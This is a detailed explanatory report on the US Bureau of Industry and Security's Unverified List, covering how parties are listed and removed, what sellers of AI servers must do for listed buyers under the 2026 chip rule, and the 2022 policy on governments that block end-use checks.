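BIS may do better with chips, for several reasons. A shipment of AI servers can be worth millions of dollars and comes from a small number of manufacturers, so it should be easier to pick out than a box of ordinary electronic components. Chips also get more political attention, and Congress has since provided money for more officers. The audit covers a period that ended in September 2023, and BIS may have improved its follow-up by now. Still, until BIS shows that it has fixed the process, it seems reasonable to assume that an unverified check on a chip buyer will not reliably lead to a listing. The exact figure of eight in 94 should carry much less weight than that general assumption.

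The watch list now matters more for chips than it did during the audit. Most sellers must now apply for a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia and the four other countries named in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026). When a seller applies, an entry on the watch list should prompt BIS to look harder at the buyer. If that entry is delayed by 706 days, or even by six months, BIS could approve a license for a company that its own officer could not find.

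### How a party gets off the list

The rule on removal is firmer than the rule on listing. BIS "may" add a party when a check fails, but it "will" remove one when it can verify the party's bona fides, normally by completing an end-use check.

The regulation lets BIS accept an alternative to a check, such as a visit by the US exporter, only when a host government's lack of cooperation prevents one. A company that was listed because it could not account for its goods, or because nobody could find it, still has to go through an actual check.

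This exception could help a Chinese company whose ministry ignores BIS's requests, but using it would be risky. The Chinese authorities might see an American supplier who inspects a server room to report to BIS as an unauthorized foreign inspector. Companies in places with milder rules could use the exception more safely, though their governments are also less likely to block the check.

A listed party must request removal in writing, sending its reasons and information that supports its bona fides to the director of BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis. It can also ask BIS only to amend its entry. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement decides and replies in writing, but the regulation sets no deadline. Unlike with the Entity List, no other department votes. The decision is final within the agency, and BIS's 2013 rule excluded UVL decisions from the ordinary appeals procedure.

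In practice, a request for removal is often a way to get the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to return for a check. According to the law firm Torres Trade Law, a check may follow a formal request, and successfully completing one is the most effective way off the list. Steptoe, another law firm, advises companies to explain their business and the transactions in question, expect follow-up questions, and adopt a written export compliance program. It says a company that cooperates can get removed. A law firm that offers this service has an interest in saying so, but BIS also has an interest in removals because they show other companies that cooperation works. BIS made that point when it removed 33 parties at once after successful checks.

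### The April 2025 removals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 18 parties to the list on April 25, 2025, and removed five. Its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025) places six of the new entries in Finland, five in China, three in Türkiye, two in Kazakhstan, and one each in Italy and the United Kingdom. The reasons for the five removals varied widely.

| Party removed | Location | On the list since | Reason for removal |
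|---|---|---|---|
| Bada Group Hong Kong Corporation | Hong Kong | July 2024 | BIS verified its bona fides |
| PNC Systems (Jiangsu) | Qidong, China | December 2023 | BIS verified its bona fides |
| Lavender General Trading | Dubai and Sharjah, UAE | October 2020 | BIS verified its bona fides |
| Sea Prince Logistics | Dubai and Sharjah, UAE | October 2020 | BIS verified its bona fides |
| Small Leopard Electronics | Hong Kong | March 2023 | BIS had moved it to the Entity List |

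Bada was removed from the list in less than ten months, while the two UAE companies stayed on it for four and a half years. BIS did not publish when each company asked for removal, or whether it asked at all, so delays by the companies may explain the difference as much as delays by the agency.

Lavender and Sea Prince had the same four addresses, and BIS added and removed them on the same days. They were presumably sister companies that passed their checks together. BIS also removed Bada, although one of its addresses, in a warehouse on San Po Street, overlapped with that of Sunway Technology Electronics, which had been on the list since 2023 and remained on it. Evidently BIS did not keep a company on the list just for sharing premises with an unverified one. This is consistent with its policy of judging each party by its own check, and it seems right for a warehouse that may have many unrelated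 tenants.

In October 2024, after BIS had put Small Leopard on the UVL, the End-User Review Committee added it to the Entity List, together with Shenzhen Dragonfly Supply Chain, a closely connected company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024) accuses Small Leopard of "dilatory and evasive conduct" during end-use checks, both before and after the UVL listing. Small Leopard had also taken part in a transaction with a buyer that the US government now understands to be a supplier to an Iranian procurement network. Sellers have since needed a license to supply either company with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

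BIS took Small Leopard off the UVL six months later to make the two lists consistent, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List* (2025). The company was on both lists for those six months. ECOM International, which had joined the UVL on the same day and shared two Hong Kong addresses with Small Leopard, did not move with it.

A removal of this kind is easy to misread. In its note on the April rule, the law firm Crowell & Moring reported that BIS had verified all five parties. A seller who relied on that note would have thought BIS had cleared Small Leopard, when the company was under a near-total ban. Sellers should therefore check the Entity List before resuming sales to a party that has left the UVL.

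### Why some companies never ask

Removal matters a lot to a company that plans to stay in business under its own name. Steptoe notes that screening software flags UVL parties and that many suppliers avoid them, even though most sales would still be lawful. The extra paperwork also deters suppliers who make many small sales at low margins. A genuine data center operator in Penang, for example, needs servers, spare parts and software updates for years. It can't easily start again under a new name because it has a lease, staff and perhaps bank loans that depend on its reputation.

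Asking to be taken off the list takes modest effort if the records are in order. In a May 2026 Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, the Commerce Department estimated that each request to change or remove an entry on the Unverified List or the Entity List takes 15 hours of work.

By contrast, the owner of a company set up to divert one or two shipments would be sensible to ignore the listing. The company's name has little value, since the owner can register another company. Asking for removal could also do harm, because BIS would want to know where the goods went, and a truthful answer could provide evidence of a violation that BIS had lacked. If the Malaysian company had sent its 12 missing servers to China, it would have to admit this, forge the records, or stall as Small Leopard did.

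The age of the entries fits this account. In April 2025 the UVL still included about three dozen Hong Kong companies that BIS first listed between 2014 and 2016. Some may have asked for removal and failed, and others may be honest businesses that no longer buy American goods. But probably few of them are still operating and eager to be removed. The Commerce Department also estimates only 20 requesters for the UVL and the Entity List combined. Since the UVL has well over 100 names and the Entity List is much longer, this suggests that most listed parties do not ask for removal.

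BIS has no good way to remove companies that have closed. Listings do not expire, and removal depends on verifying a party's bona fides, which is hardly possible once the party no longer exists. Closed companies will therefore tend to stay on the list after honest ones have been removed, which makes the list's length a poor guide to how many doubtful buyers are active.

Some doubtful companies, however, remain active under the same name. BIS listed Ling Ao Electronic Technology of Hong Kong in January 2015 and had amended its entry four times by April 2019, when the entry had three company names and nine addresses. Ling Ao was still on the list six years later.

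## What a seller must do when a chip buyer is listed

A company on the Unverified List may still buy American goods, including AI servers. The listing changes the terms of a sale but does not create a license requirement. How much the terms change depends on whether the sale already needed a license.

### How a listing changes a sale

Suppose a US distributor screens a new order and finds the buyer's name on the UVL. The order will fall into one of these situations:

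- The sale needs a license and no license exception fits. The distributor must apply for a license, as it would have done anyway, and does not need a UVL statement.
- The sale needs a license, but a license exception would have covered it. The listing rules out the exception, so the distributor must apply.
- The sale needs no license. The distributor must get a signed UVL statement before it ships.

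The bar on exceptions is in eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, which applies to every exception in the EAR. The license requirement existed before the buyer was listed, though it will feel new to a distributor that shipped to the same buyer under an exception last month.

A US exporter must also file an electronic record for any export of tangible goods that involves a listed company, whatever the goods are worth. Without a listed company, the exporter can skip this record for most destinations if the shipment needs no license and is small, generally worth $2,500 or less. The requirement therefore matters more for a replacement part or a single graphics card than for an order of AI servers, which is far above the limit.

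The filing duty covers only goods that leave the United States. Manufacturers assemble many AI servers elsewhere, particularly in Taiwan and Mexico, and a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia leaves no US export record for a BIS specialist to find. If the sale required no license, the seller would still need a UVL statement, because the statement requirement also covers reexports and in-country transfers.

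The rules apply whether the listed company is the purchaser, the end user, the ultimate consignee (who receives the goods at their destination) or an intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder that takes delivery along the way.

### The UVL statement

The regulation prescribes what the statement must contain. Someone with authority to bind the listed company has to sign and date it. According to eCFR, it must include:

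- the company's name, physical addresses, telephone and fax numbers, email address and any website, and the signatory's name and title (a post-office box alone is not enough)
- a promise not to use the goods, or pass them on, in any way that the EAR prohibits
- the end use, the end user and the country of ultimate destination
- a promise to cooperate with end-use checks on any item subject to the EAR from transactions in the last five years
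- a promise to provide copies of the statement and of the other records that the EAR requires
- a certification that the signatory has the authority to sign

The promise on end-use checks also covers past purchases. If the Malaysian company with the 12 missing servers signed a statement in order to buy ten more, it would be agreeing to give BIS full and accurate information about the missing ones.

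That promise may be a problem for a buyer in mainland China. The Chinese reporting system introduced in 2026 covers companies that promise to accept a foreign on-site verification without authorization, and a UVL statement arguably contains such a promise. An honest buyer might therefore have a legal reason not to sign. Without the signed statement, the seller could not ship the goods, even if they needed no license.

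The statement does not have to include who owns the listed company, even though having a Chinese parent can mean that a sale of AI chips needs a license. It also does not have to include serial numbers, which an officer would need to identify the machines later. The seller keeps the statement with its other export records, normally for five years, and does not have to send it to BIS, so BIS may not see it unless BIS asks for it.

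A careful seller would therefore ask for more than the regulation requires. For servers, it would ask the buyer to name its ultimate parent company and the exact site, provide evidence that the site has enough power, and name any customers who will rent or buy the machines. The seller should also record the serial numbers itself.

One statement can cover several shipments of the same items between the same parties, as long as the names, descriptions and export classification numbers remain correct. The seller must keep a log linking each shipment to the statement. For example, a seller that delivers 40 identical servers in four batches needs one statement and four log entries, but it needs a new statement if the buyer switches to a different model for the last batch.

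The statement has no expiry date, and the regulation does not expressly require a new one when only the end use changes. But a seller who knows the declared use is out of date would be foolish to rely on it.

### Goods already on their way

BIS generally includes a grace period, usually of about a month, in the rules that add names to the UVL. The section of the EAR on the UVL has none, so the seller has to look up the conditions and dates in the rule that listed its customer. The grace period covers goods that were already at the dock, on board a carrier or traveling to the port of export when the listing took effect. These goods can continue on the old terms if they leave before the deadline. Goods still in the seller's warehouse do not normally qualify.

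The November 2026 chip rule has a similar clause, which Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already en route. It gives relief only from the new chip restrictions, not from a UVL listing. A seller whose servers were on their way to a newly listed buyer in Malaysia would have to satisfy both sets of conditions.

### The chip rule of November 19, 2026

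Before the rule, the text of the EAR required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. This requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that BIS still required a license in two cases. The first was a shipment to a country in certain groups of concern, including China and other countries under a US arms embargo, though BIS exempted some that also belonged to more favored groups. The second was a shipment to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the buyer itself was.

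Singapore and Malaysia were outside the country groups of concern, so a local company with no parent company in those groups could buy advanced servers without a license. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the license requirement that BIS confirmed in May 2026 for subsidiaries of Chinese companies covers both the more powerful controlled chips under 3A090.a and the next tier under 3A090.b.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the worldwide requirement in November and added a narrower one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The government has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences ranging from import restrictions to a lower status under US export controls.

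The license requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. This lets American cloud companies keep equipping data centers in places like Johor without a license for every shipment.

The rule also restricts remote access. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over the internet was not itself subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent advanced chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a license. Sellers now need a license, in any country, if they know the chips are for a data center that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in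 China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. An order of 40 such servers would be well below it. But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds up the computing power across linked data centers, and that a license may also be necessary when a data center changes its customers after delivery. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

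### One order in six places

The table shows what a seller would need for an order of AI servers with chips from the 3A090.a tier. It assumes that the listed company is the final recipient and has no American parent, that buyers outside mainland China and Hong Kong have no Chinese parent, and that the new data-center control does not apply. The last column instead covers chips too weak for either controlled tier, such as those in many ordinary graphics cards.

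| Location of listed buyer | AI servers just before November 19, 2026 | AI servers since November 19, 2026 | Lower-grade chips, before and since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | License | License | UVL statement, unless a military or other restricted use requires a license |
| Hong Kong | License | License | Same as mainland China |
| Singapore | UVL statement | License | UVL statement |
| Malaysia | UVL statement | License | UVL statement |
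| United Arab Emirates | License, except for approved recipients | License, presumably with the same exception | UVL statement |
| Finland | UVL statement | UVL statement | UVL statement |

In mainland China and Hong Kong, the listing adds no formal step for advanced servers because the seller already needed a license. It could still affect BIS's decision on that license. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures" (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury adds that the recipient's customer checks must be designed to prevent unauthorized remote access. An exporter could hardly certify this for a company that BIS cannot find. A large university listed only because the Chinese ministry never scheduled a visit might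 have a better case.

The November rule made the most difference in Singapore and Malaysia. Before it, if BIS had put the Malaysian trading company on the UVL for losing track of 12 servers, the company could still have ordered 40 more by signing a form. The seller must now apply for a license, which BIS can refuse. For advanced chips, this requirement is a much stronger barrier than the listing was, and it also applies to doubtful buyers whom BIS has never checked.

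The last row uses Finland, where BIS added six entries to the UVL in April 2025, to represent the many countries where advanced chips need no license unless the buyer or the use creates a requirement. In those countries, the UVL statement is still the main legal obstacle for a listed buyer. The old worldwide license requirement formally applied to Finland too, so a very literal reader could have argued that the sale needed a license and therefore did not need a UVL statement. BIS would probably not have accepted that argument from a seller who had neither a license nor a statement.

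#### The exception for the Emirates

BIS relaxed its rules for the UAE in July 2026. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of approved recipient that can receive advanced chips without a license: UAE government agencies; the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42; and the US companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. A small trading company in Dubai is not an approved recipient, so shipping it servers for its own use still requires a license.

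The legal basis for this has been somewhat uncertain since November. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS wrote the UAE requirement into the regulations only for the weaker 3A090.b tier. For the stronger tier, BIS said in the rule's preamble that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement there, but it has now rescinded the worldwide requirement. It would be strange to require a license for the weaker chips and not the stronger ones, so BIS presumably kept both requirements, but a seller should confirm this in the amended text before shipping.

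The exception can also cover sales through a listed intermediary, because the ultimate consignee and every end user must be approved but the purchaser does not have to be. For example, a listed trading company in Dubai might buy AI servers and thermal imaging cameras for Microsoft's data center there. The servers need no license, so the seller can ship them once the trading company signs a UVL statement. The cameras need a license, and the exception that would normally cover them, Strategic Trade Authorization, is unavailable because a party to the sale is on the UVL.

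The same thing can happen in Malaysia. If a listed trader buys advanced servers for the local subsidiary of a US company, the November license requirement does not apply, and the trader only has to sign a UVL statement. This is less alarming than a sale to the trader itself, because an identifiable American company is supposed to receive the servers. The seller should confirm with that company that it ordered them, and preferably deliver them directly to its site.

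### Chips near the control limits

A UVL listing has a much greater effect on some sales to China. Since 2023, the EAR has included a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for certain chips just below BIS's main limits. A seller using it sends BIS the chip's performance, the names of the parties, and the volume and value of the shipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024). In April 2024, BIS split off a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, and kept NAC for China, Macau and other arms-embargoed destinations, and for companies whose headquarters or parent company is there.

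Once BIS lists a Chinese buyer, its suppliers can no longer use NAC and have to apply for a license for the same chips. Even if BIS grants the license, months of waiting would seriously hurt a trading company with customers expecting delivery. Suppliers also can't use NAC when the buyer purchases through a forwarder or other agent, since the listed company would normally still be the end user or consignee.

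Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed several exceptions for advanced chips that came from the AI Diffusion Rule but kept one for manufacturing, Advanced Compute Manufacturing. A trading company that resells finished servers would have little use for that exception.

Chips below both tiers usually need no license, even for China, so they need no license exception either. If the buyer is listed, the UVL statement may be the only special requirement. These chips are less useful for training frontier AI models, so a mistaken sale would do less harm. But the statement is a weak safeguard, because the seller learns only what the buyer chooses to declare and BIS has no application to review.

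### Where sellers go wrong

A seller who searches only for the name on the order can easily miss a listed company, because Chinese names may have several English spellings and some companies, like Ling Ao, use several names. Sellers should also search for addresses and known alternative names, and repeat the search just before shipment in case BIS has changed the list since the order.

An address match proves little by itself, so the seller should ask about the connection before deciding. A listed buyer's sister company does not need to sign a UVL statement just because the two are related. But the relationship may lead the seller to a Chinese parent, in which case an order for advanced chips needs a license. For this reason, Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners.

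Another common weakness is screening only the customer. Suppose a reputable data center operator in Helsinki orders servers and uses a listed freight forwarder in Hong Kong as an intermediate consignee. The forwarder must sign a UVL statement even though the operator is not on the list, and the seller cannot use a license exception while the forwarder is involved. The simplest solution is often to use another forwarder, but the seller should find out why the customer chose to route the goods through Hong Kong.

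A signed UVL statement does not replace a license, though sellers can mistake it for permission to ship. If a listed company in Singapore signed one in June 2026 but turned out to have a parent in Shenzhen, the seller still needed a license for the servers. The company could have completed the statement truthfully without mentioning its parent.

False statements are harder to deal with. A listed buyer might declare that 40 servers are for its own data center when it intends to resell them in China. The regulation does not require the seller to visit the site, but the seller should ask questions if the address is in a small office block that could not power that many servers, or if the buyer wants no installation, support or warranty for such expensive equipment. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness if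 the seller deliberately avoided looking. Having the buyer's statement on file does not protect a seller that had good reason to disbelieve it.

### Penalties and refusals

A seller who ships without a required statement, record or license breaks the EAR, even if the buyer later uses the goods lawfully. BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without proving intent. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $12 million order of 40 servers, the maximum would be $24 million. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which could be worse than a fine for a chip distributor.

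These are maximums, and a seller who forgot one log entry would normally face far less. BIS considers the harm, the seller's compliance program and whether the seller reported the violation itself. A listed buyer who lies in a UVL statement also breaks the EAR, but the US government may have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States, and can collect one from the seller much more easily.

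This is a good reason to refuse listed buyers altogether, and many sellers do, according to the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe may overstate how common refusals are, because law firms hear mainly from companies that have lost suppliers. There seems to be no public count of refusals.

Paperwork is unlikely to be the main reason a seller of AI servers would avoid a listed buyer. The Federal Register gives official estimates of three minutes for an electronic export record and about half an hour for a license application. A distributor would tolerate far more than that for a $12 million order. The risk of a penalty probably matters more, as does the damage to the seller's relationship with BIS if the servers turn up in China.

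That risk matters more to some sellers than to others. A large manufacturer will need licenses from BIS for years to come and can often find another customer for scarce chips, so it loses little by refusing one listed buyer. A small reseller in Singapore may want the sale more and have less to lose. It must follow the same rules if the servers are subject to the EAR, but selling them to another local company creates no US export record.

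## What BIS does when a government blocks checks

A seller can ship many goods to a company on the UVL after getting a signed statement. That is a mild consequence if the company's government refuses all checks for years, as China did before October 2022. BIS had no stronger measure for this situation. Since the 2013 rule, it could add a buyer to the Entity List over a failed check only if the buyer had obstructed the check, and many of these companies had only waited for a ministry to answer.

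On October 7, 2022, BIS issued a memorandum and a final rule on governments that block checks. The memorandum, "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks" by Matthew Axelrod, then Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, sets a timetable for acting against companies that BIS cannot check. The final rule, published at 87 FR 61971, widened the grounds for adding parties to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It refers to a "sustained" lack of cooperation by a host government but gives no number of days. Because the timetable is in the memorandum and not the rule, BIS can change or drop it without amending the EAR.

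### The two 60-day periods

A check must take place within 60 days of BIS requesting it, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. If the host government prevents the check during that time, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the UVL. If the government still prevents the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the UVL on October 7, 2022, the second 60-day period began that day.

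BIS can extend either period in "rare" cases if the government's failure is due to "extenuating circumstances", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). These would presumably include a natural disaster but probably not a ministry's backlog.

Suppose BIS asks the Chinese ministry on January 4, 2027, to schedule a visit to the Shanghai data center operator that is willing to show its servers, and the ministry never replies. The table assumes that BIS takes four weeks to publish the UVL listing and that the Entity List process takes two months.

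| Date | What happens | Effect on sales to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | BIS requests the check | None |
| March 5 | The first 60 days end and BIS starts the UVL process | None |
| April 2 | The UVL listing takes effect | No license exceptions; a UVL statement for goods that need no license |
| June 1 | The second 60 days end and BIS starts the Entity List process | No further change |
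| August 1 | The Entity List entry takes effect, if the End-User Review Committee approves it | A license for all goods specified in the entry |

The operator already needed a license for advanced AI servers, so the last step would affect its other purchases more. If the entry covered everything subject to the EAR, as Small Leopard's does, suppliers would need a license even for ordinary servers and spare parts.

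Neither deadline automatically puts a company on a list, although BIS wrote in its review of 2022 that the policy "moves parties" from one list to the next. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes each deadline as the start of a process, but warns that a company could reach the Entity List shortly after four months. That would require BIS to publish the UVL listing almost at once and the committee to act just as quickly. In the example, the process takes nearly seven months.

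The timetable also takes up most of the 180-day limit on checks in mainland China. In the example, 148 days pass between the request and the second deadline. Unless BIS made the request within about a month of shipment, the limit for that shipment would expire before BIS could begin the Entity List process. The ministry could then reply that BIS was too late. But BIS could presumably still verify the operator through a more recent purchase, and the rule contains no exception for a government that lets the time run out.

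Suppliers cannot easily tell whether the second period is running, because BIS does not publish its specific reason for a UVL listing. BIS added 31 Chinese parties on the day of the memorandum, and the law firm WSGR told its clients that all of them were in their final 60 days. Akin Gump thought it unclear which listings, if any, resulted from the government's conduct. Akin Gump's reading seems better, since BIS gave the same general reason for all 31, but a cautious supplier would plan as if WSGR were right. Akin Gump also suggests that companies find ways to learn about requests for checks from their foreign business partners, since a supplier that hears of a request only when BIS lists its customer has little time to adjust.

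### The change to section 744.11

Section 744.11 of the EAR lists the grounds for adding companies to the Entity List. Its 2008 example about end-use checks required a connection, or "nexus", between the company's conduct and the failure of the check. BIS could not show this connection if a government ministry had never scheduled the check.

The October rule changed the text in several places:

- BIS added the words "at significant risk" to the heading and opening of the section, which had referred to entities acting contrary to US interests.
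- A new sentence recognizes that a company may pose a significant risk through circumstances "outside of its own control". The text gives a host government's sustained lack of cooperation as an example.
- BIS divided the example about end-use checks in two. One part keeps the old test of the company's own conduct. The other covers a host government's sustained failure to schedule and facilitate a check on a company that is already on the UVL.

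The new part of the example also requires the committee to believe that reviewing sales to the company in advance would help BIS prevent violations. This condition is probably not hard to meet, since BIS learns something from almost any license application, but it means the committee must consider more than the number of days that have passed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the change on the purpose of checks, which is to reduce the risk that buyers will divert goods. When a government prevents a check, BIS cannot settle its doubts about the buyer. BIS concluded that such a buyer may be at significant risk of involvement in activities contrary to US interests, even if the risk comes from the government's actions. It also regards a government's sustained and deliberate prevention of a check as contrary to US interests in itself.

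This argument better supports conclusions about what BIS knows than about what the company is likely to do. A blocked visit is not evidence that this particular buyer has diverted anything, although it makes diversion harder to detect, and a buyer who knows no inspector will come has less reason to obey the rules. The "specific and articulable facts" that an Entity List decision requires may be little more than the dates of BIS's requests and the ministry's failure to answer them. Those facts would have been a weak basis for an entry under the old wording, which is why BIS needed the amendment.

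The sentence about circumstances outside a company's control is not limited to companies on the UVL, and the examples in the section are only illustrative. BIS could therefore argue that it may add a company directly to the Entity List in an urgent case. So far, it seems to have followed the sequence in the memorandum. LexBlog reports that the first Entity List entries under the new ground were for nine Russian parties already on the UVL.

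### The committee's vote

BIS can start the process of adding a company to the Entity List but cannot complete it alone, because an addition requires a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee. When the Treasury does not vote, Commerce needs the support of two of the other three departments (State, Defense and Energy), because a tie is not a majority. A decision can also be appealed to a higher body within the government.

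Removing a company from the Entity List, or changing its entry, takes a unanimous committee vote. The Shanghai operator would first need its ministry to allow a check, and then every department on the committee would have to agree to remove it. BIS can act alone on the UVL. It removed nine Chinese parties on the day of the memorandum, and Akin Gump notes that seven of them had been on the list only since that February. A company that moves from the UVL to the Entity List loses this fairly quick way out.

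The other departments may also have reasons to hesitate. In Export Compliance Daily's *50% Rule Could Make Entity List Additions More Difficult* (2025), Axelrod, who had by then left BIS, thought the proposal to extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones could make it harder for BIS to get the four departments to agree. The Defense Department, for example, would need to make sure that a new entry did not indirectly affect its contractors. If the rule returns after its current suspension, the committee will have more to consider before it lists a large Chinese company with many subsidiaries, even when the only complaint is that a ministry has not answered.

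### When the clock does not apply

The 60-day policy covers only one of the ways in which a check can fail.

| Why the check failed | Does the policy apply? | Possible ground for the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| The host government does not schedule it | Yes | The government's sustained lack of cooperation, once the company is on the UVL |
| The company refuses access, lies or stalls | No | The company's own obstruction |
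| Nobody can find the company | No | Evidence of false information, diversion or other risky conduct |
| The company cannot account for the goods | No | Evidence of false information, diversion or other risky conduct |

BIS can add a company that obstructs a check to the Entity List without a waiting period. In September 2025, for instance, it announced an entry for AR Sales, an Indian company that had diverted or tried to divert US goods to Russia. The committee also found that the company's delays, evasions or misleading conduct had prevented checks or made them inaccurate. BIS did not have to show that the Indian government had delayed any checks.

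BIS treats a company that has vanished differently. If an officer visits a trading company's registered office in Hong Kong and finds an empty room, BIS can put the company on the UVL. But the second 60-day period does not begin, because no government has prevented the check, so the company could stay on the UVL for years.

To go further, BIS needs evidence about the company itself. An address the company had never occupied could count as false information that made the check useless, but an address that was correct at the time of the order would not. BIS might instead find shipping records showing that the goods went on to a prohibited buyer. The section also includes a broader example, conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, but BIS must still identify some conduct. Gathering this evidence can take much longer than the two 60-day periods. The policy therefore puts more time pressure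 on a university with a well-known address than on a trading company that has disappeared.

The policy also doesn't cover the Malaysian company with 12 missing servers. Its government allowed the visit, and the officer inspected the other 28 machines. BIS would need to find out what happened to the missing servers, or show that the manager lied about them.

Cases are harder to classify when a company blames its government, as many Chinese companies have done, according to WSGR. The explanation may well be true, given China's rules on foreign inspections, but a company with something to hide can give the same one. BIS can test the claim if the ministry eventually offers a date for the check. If the company then postpones for its own reasons, BIS can treat the delay as the company's obstruction.

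### Is the policy fair to the companies?

The obvious objection is that companies suffer for decisions they do not make. The Shanghai operator cannot lawfully invite an American inspector on its own, and it may have little influence over the ministry. Yet it could lose its suppliers, and those suppliers would lose a customer. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* notes that a failed check affects both the foreign company and the exporter's ability to ship.

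BIS answers that it must prevent diversion no matter who is responsible for the missing check. In a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily, Axelrod said the listings were meant "to prevent the risk of diversion" of US technology that could harm national security. On this view, a license requirement is a precaution and does not mean that the company has done anything wrong.

BIS has a good reason to require a license in these cases. If it could never go beyond the UVL, a government could protect every company in the country from the Entity List's consequences for a failed check by refusing all visits. This is a weaker reason for refusing nearly every license or requiring a unanimous vote for removal. The committee chooses the license policy for each entry, so it could have BIS review applications case by case when a company's only known problem is that its government blocks checks. BIS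 could also publish the reason for the listing, so that suppliers would not assume the company had diverted goods. An honest company would still face delays, but not an effective ban.

The policy is also meant to make governments cooperate. BIS cannot directly penalize a foreign ministry for ignoring a request, but it can make the delay expensive for companies, which may then complain to the ministry. The risk of diversion alone does not justify this pressure. BIS would also need evidence that governments respond to it, and a company with no political influence could bear the cost without being able to change anything.

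### Whether the memorandum is still in force

The memorandum is probably still in force in December 2026, though the evidence is thin. A November 2025 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement Policy Memoranda* page still lists it, and there seems to be no public notice withdrawing it. Another BIS page has the same heading with no memoranda under it, only industry guidance, but this may only reflect how the website displays its documents. David Peters now holds Axelrod's old post and could presumably replace the memorandum with his own. The amendment to section 744.11 is more secure because it does not depend on the memorandum and BIS would have to issue another rule to undo it.

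It is less clear that BIS staff follow the timetable. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covered three versions of BIS's targeting guidelines. The latest was from May 2023, seven months after the memorandum, yet the auditors found that nominating a party for the UVL was still optional. They did not list the memorandum among the guidance they reviewed. Few of the failed checks in the audit may have involved a government's refusal, but a specialist who relied on the guidelines could easily have missed the deadlines. BIS has promised the auditors new nomination guidance, which would be a sensible place to include them.

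Even if BIS staff start the second process on time, the committee may not act. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that BIS made no additions to the Entity List between October 2025 and June 26, 2026. From 2018 to 2024, it made additions every 35 days on average. Any company whose second 60 days ended during that gap therefore stayed off the list at least until late June, whether or not BIS had started the process.

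## What the 2022 policy changed in China and Russia

China let BIS resume end-use checks in 2022 after a gap of about two years. BIS credits its policy of October 7, which seems to have been part of the reason. The first visits took place some months before the policy existed, but BIS cleared Chinese companies much faster once it had threatened to move them to the Entity List. Russia did not give way, and BIS carried out the threat against nine Russian parties. It does not seem to have done so against any Chinese company.

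### The first visits came before the policy

On February 8, 2022, BIS added 33 Chinese parties to the UVL. Judging by their names and addresses, most were manufacturers or research institutions with fixed premises, such as a turbine-blade maker in Wuxi and a chemistry laboratory at Hunan University. BIS presumably knew where to find them but could not get permission to visit.

Two of the 33 were subsidiaries of WuXi Biologics, a drug manufacturer whose shares trade in Hong Kong. After the listing, the company said it had imported bioreactor controllers and filters with US approval for ten years and did not resell them. It blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for the lack of checks over the previous two years. WuXi Biologics (2022) later said that US officials had inspected the subsidiary in Wuxi that June, in coordination with the Chinese commerce ministry. Reuters' *Wuxi Biologics takes step to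 getting off U.S. 'unverified'* reported that the company's shares rose by as much as 12.2 percent on the day the news came out.

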